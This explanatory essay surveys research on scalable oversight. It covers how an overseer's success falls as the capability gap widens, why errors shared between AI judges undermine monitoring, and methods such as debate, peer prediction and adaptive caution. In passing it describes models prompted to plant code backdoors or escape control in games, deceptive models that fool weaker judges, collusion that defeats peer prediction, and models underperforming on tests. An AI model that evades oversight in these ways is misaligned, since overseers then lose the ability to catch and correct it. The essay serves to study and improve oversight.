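Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) used Elo ratings in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* to study how success at oversight changes with the gap between overseer and overseen. They had up to 14 language models play games in which one side tries to defeat oversight and the other tries to maintain it, and gave each model a separate rating for each role. They measured general ability by the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers.

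They model a player's rating in a game as a function of its general ability g, with a slope between two plateaus:

- R₁, if g is at or below g₁
- R₁ + α(g − g₁), if g is between g₁ and g₂
- R₂, if g is at or above g₂

Below g₁, a player is too weak for small improvements to help, just as a slightly cleverer toddler still loses at chess. Above g₂, the player has mastered the game, so more ability adds nothing, as in noughts and crosses. Between g₁ and g₂, each point of general ability adds α points to the rating.

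The same general gap can therefore affect the overseer's chance of winning very differently. If α is 0.5 for both roles, a general gap of 400 points shrinks to 200 points in the game, and the overseer's chance of winning is 24% instead of 9%. If both players are above g₂, the gap has no effect. In a simple counting game, the ratings showed both plateaus and the slope. For the oversight games, Engels and colleagues used a simpler curve wherever it fitted the data well enough.

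| Game | What the overseer has to do | What happens as general ability rises | Estimated success at a 400-point general gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy in a group of six | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | Both sides improve, attackers faster | 10.0% |
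| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Overseers improve, the AI doesn't | 9.4% |

The judge's success rate of 51.7% in Debate is barely better than chance, because a judge that picks a side at random is right half the time. Random play almost never succeeds in the other games, so the comparison that makes Debate look about five times as safe as Wargames is misleading.

Backdoor Code shows how hard it is to interpret a rating. Attackers' ratings rose steeply with model strength because stronger models produced working backdoors more often, not because they hid them better. Overseers caught working backdoors about as often whether a strong or a weak model had written them.

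### When a chain of overseers is too long

The percentages in the table assume that the operator can use intermediate overseers. In *nested oversight*, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Each step covers a smaller gap than direct oversight would, but all the steps have to succeed.

Suppose each point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating in both roles, and an overseer has an advantage of A points over an equally able opponent. If n equal steps cover a general gap of G points, the chance that they all succeed is

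[1 / (1 + 10^((G/n − A)/400))]ⁿ

With G = 400 and A = 400, a single step succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps, each succeeds 76% of the time, so the whole chain succeeds 58% of the time. Three steps lower this to 56%, because the added step's risk of failure outweighs the benefit of smaller gaps. If the overseer has no advantage (A = 0), a single step succeeds 9% of the time and a two-step chain 6%.

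If the operator plans two steps for a gap of 400 points but the gap is really 600, the chain's chance of success is 41% instead of the expected 58%. The best plan for the true gap, three steps, would have had a 44% chance, so choosing the wrong number of steps lowers the chance of success by only three percentage points. The greater danger is that the operator goes ahead because 58% seemed acceptable, when no chain could have done better than 44%.

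Small errors also matter when oversight has to succeed repeatedly. If each round has a 1% chance of failure, at least one failure becomes more likely than not after about 69 rounds, or after about 35 rounds if the chance is 2%.

For the four games, Engels and colleagues chose the number of steps that gave the best result at each gap. In Debate, Mafia and Wargames, more steps worked better as the gap grew. In Backdoor Code, two steps were best for a middle range of gaps and one step was best for larger gaps, because attackers improve faster than overseers.

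These percentages come from a model of the risk, not from observed failures of oversight. The most and least capable models in the experiments were only 274 Arena points apart, so a gap of 400 extends the fitted lines beyond the data. In the Backdoor Code games, the strongest attackers succeeded only about half the time against the weakest overseers. The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent. The models tried to defeat oversight because they were prompted to, and all date from early 2025 or before.

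### Why one number can mislead

An Arena rating averages over many kinds of conversation, but an overseer's ability varies between tasks. In *BaRe-Mem* (2026), a study of how agents should weigh advice, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 87.3% on one task and 29.8% on another, while Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 53.6% and 75.8%. Averaging these results would make the two models look about equally able, although either could be far behind the other on a given task. General ability still gives some guidance. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) found that judging ability roughly followed general capability across its tasks.

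A rating also leaves out whether the overseer makes the same mistakes as the system it oversees. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had two models judge the same claims. If the models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If one model wrongly accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%, and their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time. With a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, this rises to about 2.5%. The maximum is 5%, which occurs when the weaker model also accepts every false claim that the better one does. The operator gets no warning about these claims because the models agree on them.

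A weaker overseer can therefore be the better choice. Suppose a system accepts 10% of false claims. Overseer A accepts only 5%, but the system accepts all of those too, so A catches half of the system's errors. Overseer B accepts 20%, but its errors are independent of the system's, so it catches 80% of them. B also raises many more false alarms, which people have to resolve. Comparing the overseers' ratings would suggest that A is better both at avoiding false alarms and at catching the system's errors.

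*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* measures how similar two models' mistakes are by comparing their observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The measure compares the probabilities the models give each answer option, so two different wrong answers don't count as agreement. Nine judges graded other models' answers without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, and the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65 after an adjustment for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from its smaller sibling Qwen2.5-7B correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama scored ten percentage points higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions. This fits Nie and colleagues' finding that models were over-optimistic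 about their siblings, but the effect also extends to similar models from other families.

Models also seem to make more similar mistakes as they improve. Goel, Strüber and colleagues found this trend among 130 models when they compared models of similar accuracy from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among accurate models, and among models from the same developer.

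Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer judges on choosing the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. With n judges and an average correlation of ρ, the panel's average error rate is only as reliable as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. For these three, that is 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4.

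Choosing an overseer from a different developer may not help much. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, frontier models from different developers shared errors about as much as three Gemini models did. Gorbett and colleagues read verdicts from models' activations in two ways. With the first, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the second, that share rose slightly.

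Frontier and weaker open models shared far fewer errors, with an average correlation of 0.07. Adding five open models to six frontier ones raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. However, a panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3%, so independent errors don't make up for low accuracy.

### How judges respond to a stronger adviser

If overseers could tell from a system's arguments how capable it is, operators might not need to estimate the gap. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had two models judge claims about COVID-19 and the climate after talking to a stronger or a weaker adviser. GPT-4o relied more on the stronger adviser, while Qwen-2.5-7B was equally swayed by both.

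GPT-4o's sensitivity isn't necessarily good judgement. The researchers assigned each adviser a side to argue, which was the wrong one in half the cases, so stronger advisers were no more likely to be right. GPT-4o may also have responded to better arguments without judging the adviser's ability. Both judges became much less accurate when an adviser argued for the wrong answer.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier experiments by Khan and colleagues in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result. The advisers argued for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge that always agreed would be right only 50% of the time. But if advisers choose their own side, agreeing more with the stronger ones can be sensible.

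A judge may also mistake confidence for ability. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), AI judges assessed whether agents had completed their tasks. A remark from someone who admitted they had only skimmed the work reversed 11% of the judges' initially correct verdicts, while a more forceful remark reversed 31%.

Even an accurate estimate of a system's average ability is of limited help in judging its individual answers. Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people difficult questions and an AI model that they described as usually but not always right. The model was right on 75% of the questions, so people who always accepted its answers would score 75% without catching a single mistake. Reading arguments for both answers beforehand improved accuracy on questions the model got wrong but gave no overall advantage. In a second study, people who checked the model's answers online became more confident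 in them, even when they were wrong.

### Methods that need less knowledge of the gap

*Peer prediction* avoids asking a weak overseer whether an answer is right. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapt it from research on getting honest answers from crowds. One model, the source, answers a question, and so does another, the target. A third model, which can be very weak, predicts the target's answer before and after reading the source's. The source receives

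score = log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

Suppose the predictor gives a 50% chance that the target will answer "yes". This rises to 80% if the source says "yes" and falls to 20% if it says "no". A source that thinks the answer is "yes" also expects the target to say "yes" 80% of the time. With natural logarithms, its expected score for answering honestly is

0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5) = 0.19

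If it lies and says "no", its expected score is

0.8 × log(0.2/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.8/0.5) = −0.64

An answer that gives the predictor no information scores zero. Honest answers score highest here, and the predictor never needs to know whether "yes" is correct. The predictor itself is scored on how accurate its probabilities are.

Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models share the same beliefs about how the answers are related, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no model can expect to gain by lying while the others are honest. They also prove that, under the same condition, no other equilibrium gives a higher reward. When the models' beliefs differ, these results still hold approximately if the groups of models and predictors are large and varied.

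In their experiments, peer prediction worked better when the gap was wider. Ordinary AI judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the difference was more than a hundredfold. The researchers also trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, then retrained it on peer-prediction scores from a 135-million-parameter predictor. The larger model regained most of its lost accuracy, and these scores worked better than the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge. An operator using this method could therefore badly misjudge the gap without much harm, at least if size is a fair guide to ability.

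The scores rank the models but don't show whether any of them is good enough. The method also took about 20 to 80 hours of GPU time on 37,000 questions, compared with 10 to 30 for an ordinary AI judge. More seriously, the proofs don't cover collusion. If every model in the example swapped "yes" and "no", their answers would predict one another just as well, and each model's expected score would still be 0.19. Honest models that share a misconception would also predict one another's wrong answers, so peer prediction doesn't solve the problem of shared errors.

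Debate makes a judge less dependent on a single strong adviser by giving that adviser an equally strong opponent. In Rahman and colleagues' study, people judged 70.1% of claims correctly after a debate and 60.0% after hearing one adviser. Qwen-2.5-7B, which couldn't tell strong advisers from weak ones, gained 19 percentage points in accuracy from debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that judges were about four points more accurate with its best-trained debaters than with less trained ones, but training single advisers had no such effect.

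Much of the benefit of debate may come from hearing both sides rather than from the exchange itself. In the same study, judges were right 68% of the time with a single adviser and 75% when they read separate cases for both answers. An operator could get this benefit without running a full debate.

Recent results conflict on whether debate helps weaker AI judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that it does, whereas *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) finds a benefit only for people. The capability gap still matters, since more capable judges did better in Engels and colleagues' debates.

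Another approach is to accept an answer only after it passes a series of checks. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes checks that each have a limited chance of passing a false claim. If that chance is at most 50% and their errors are independent, a false claim will pass seven checks less than 1% of the time, no matter how capable the system that made it is. This works only if someone can design such checks for the task.

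### Measuring the overseer and leaving a margin

The most direct way to check whether an overseer is good enough is to test it on the task. In the code-review example, the operator could plant 100 known flaws and count how many the overseer catches. If it catches 40, its true rate is probably between 30% and 50%, which is enough to reject the assumed 80%. The planted flaws need to resemble real ones, and the operator has to repeat the test when either model changes.

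Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with trusted answers, which can reveal mistakes the judges share as well as each judge's accuracy. These answers are hardest to get for tasks where a system is far ahead of people. A system may also perform below its ability during a test, so the measured gap can be smaller than the real one.

Gorbett and colleagues can detect some shared errors without knowing the correct answers. They give two models a pair of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. Exactly one is true, so if both models accept both claims, they share an error. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in ten of 100 pairs, and in six of those they also both accept the true one. The test then shows a shared error rate of at least 6%. It misses the other four errors because at least one model accepted only the false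 claim, which the test can't distinguish from accepting only the true one. A low result therefore doesn't show that an overseer is safe to use.

When the gap remains uncertain, the operator can plan for the worst plausible case. If the overseer is probably 200 points behind but could be 400 behind, the operator should assume a 9% chance of success rather than 24%.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the margin from experience and don't need an estimate of the gap. Several weak overseers score each action that an agent might take, and the method penalises actions whose scores differ from those of a cautious default, such as doing nothing. The weight of this penalty, λ, changes after every action:

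new λ = λ + η × (loss − target loss rate)

Here the loss is 1 if the action caused harm and 0 if it didn't, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With a target of 5% and η = 1, a harmful action raises λ by 0.95 and a safe one lowers it by 0.05, so 19 safe actions cancel out one harmful one. If the overseers are weaker than expected, more harm occurs and the agent becomes more cautious.

Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss settles at or below the target if enough caution always leads to safe actions. In tests on programming tasks and text-based games, the rate of harmful actions stayed close to the target. But the method reacts only to harm that someone notices, and it becomes more cautious only after the harm has happened. It suits frequent, minor failures much better than a single failure that the operator can't tolerate.
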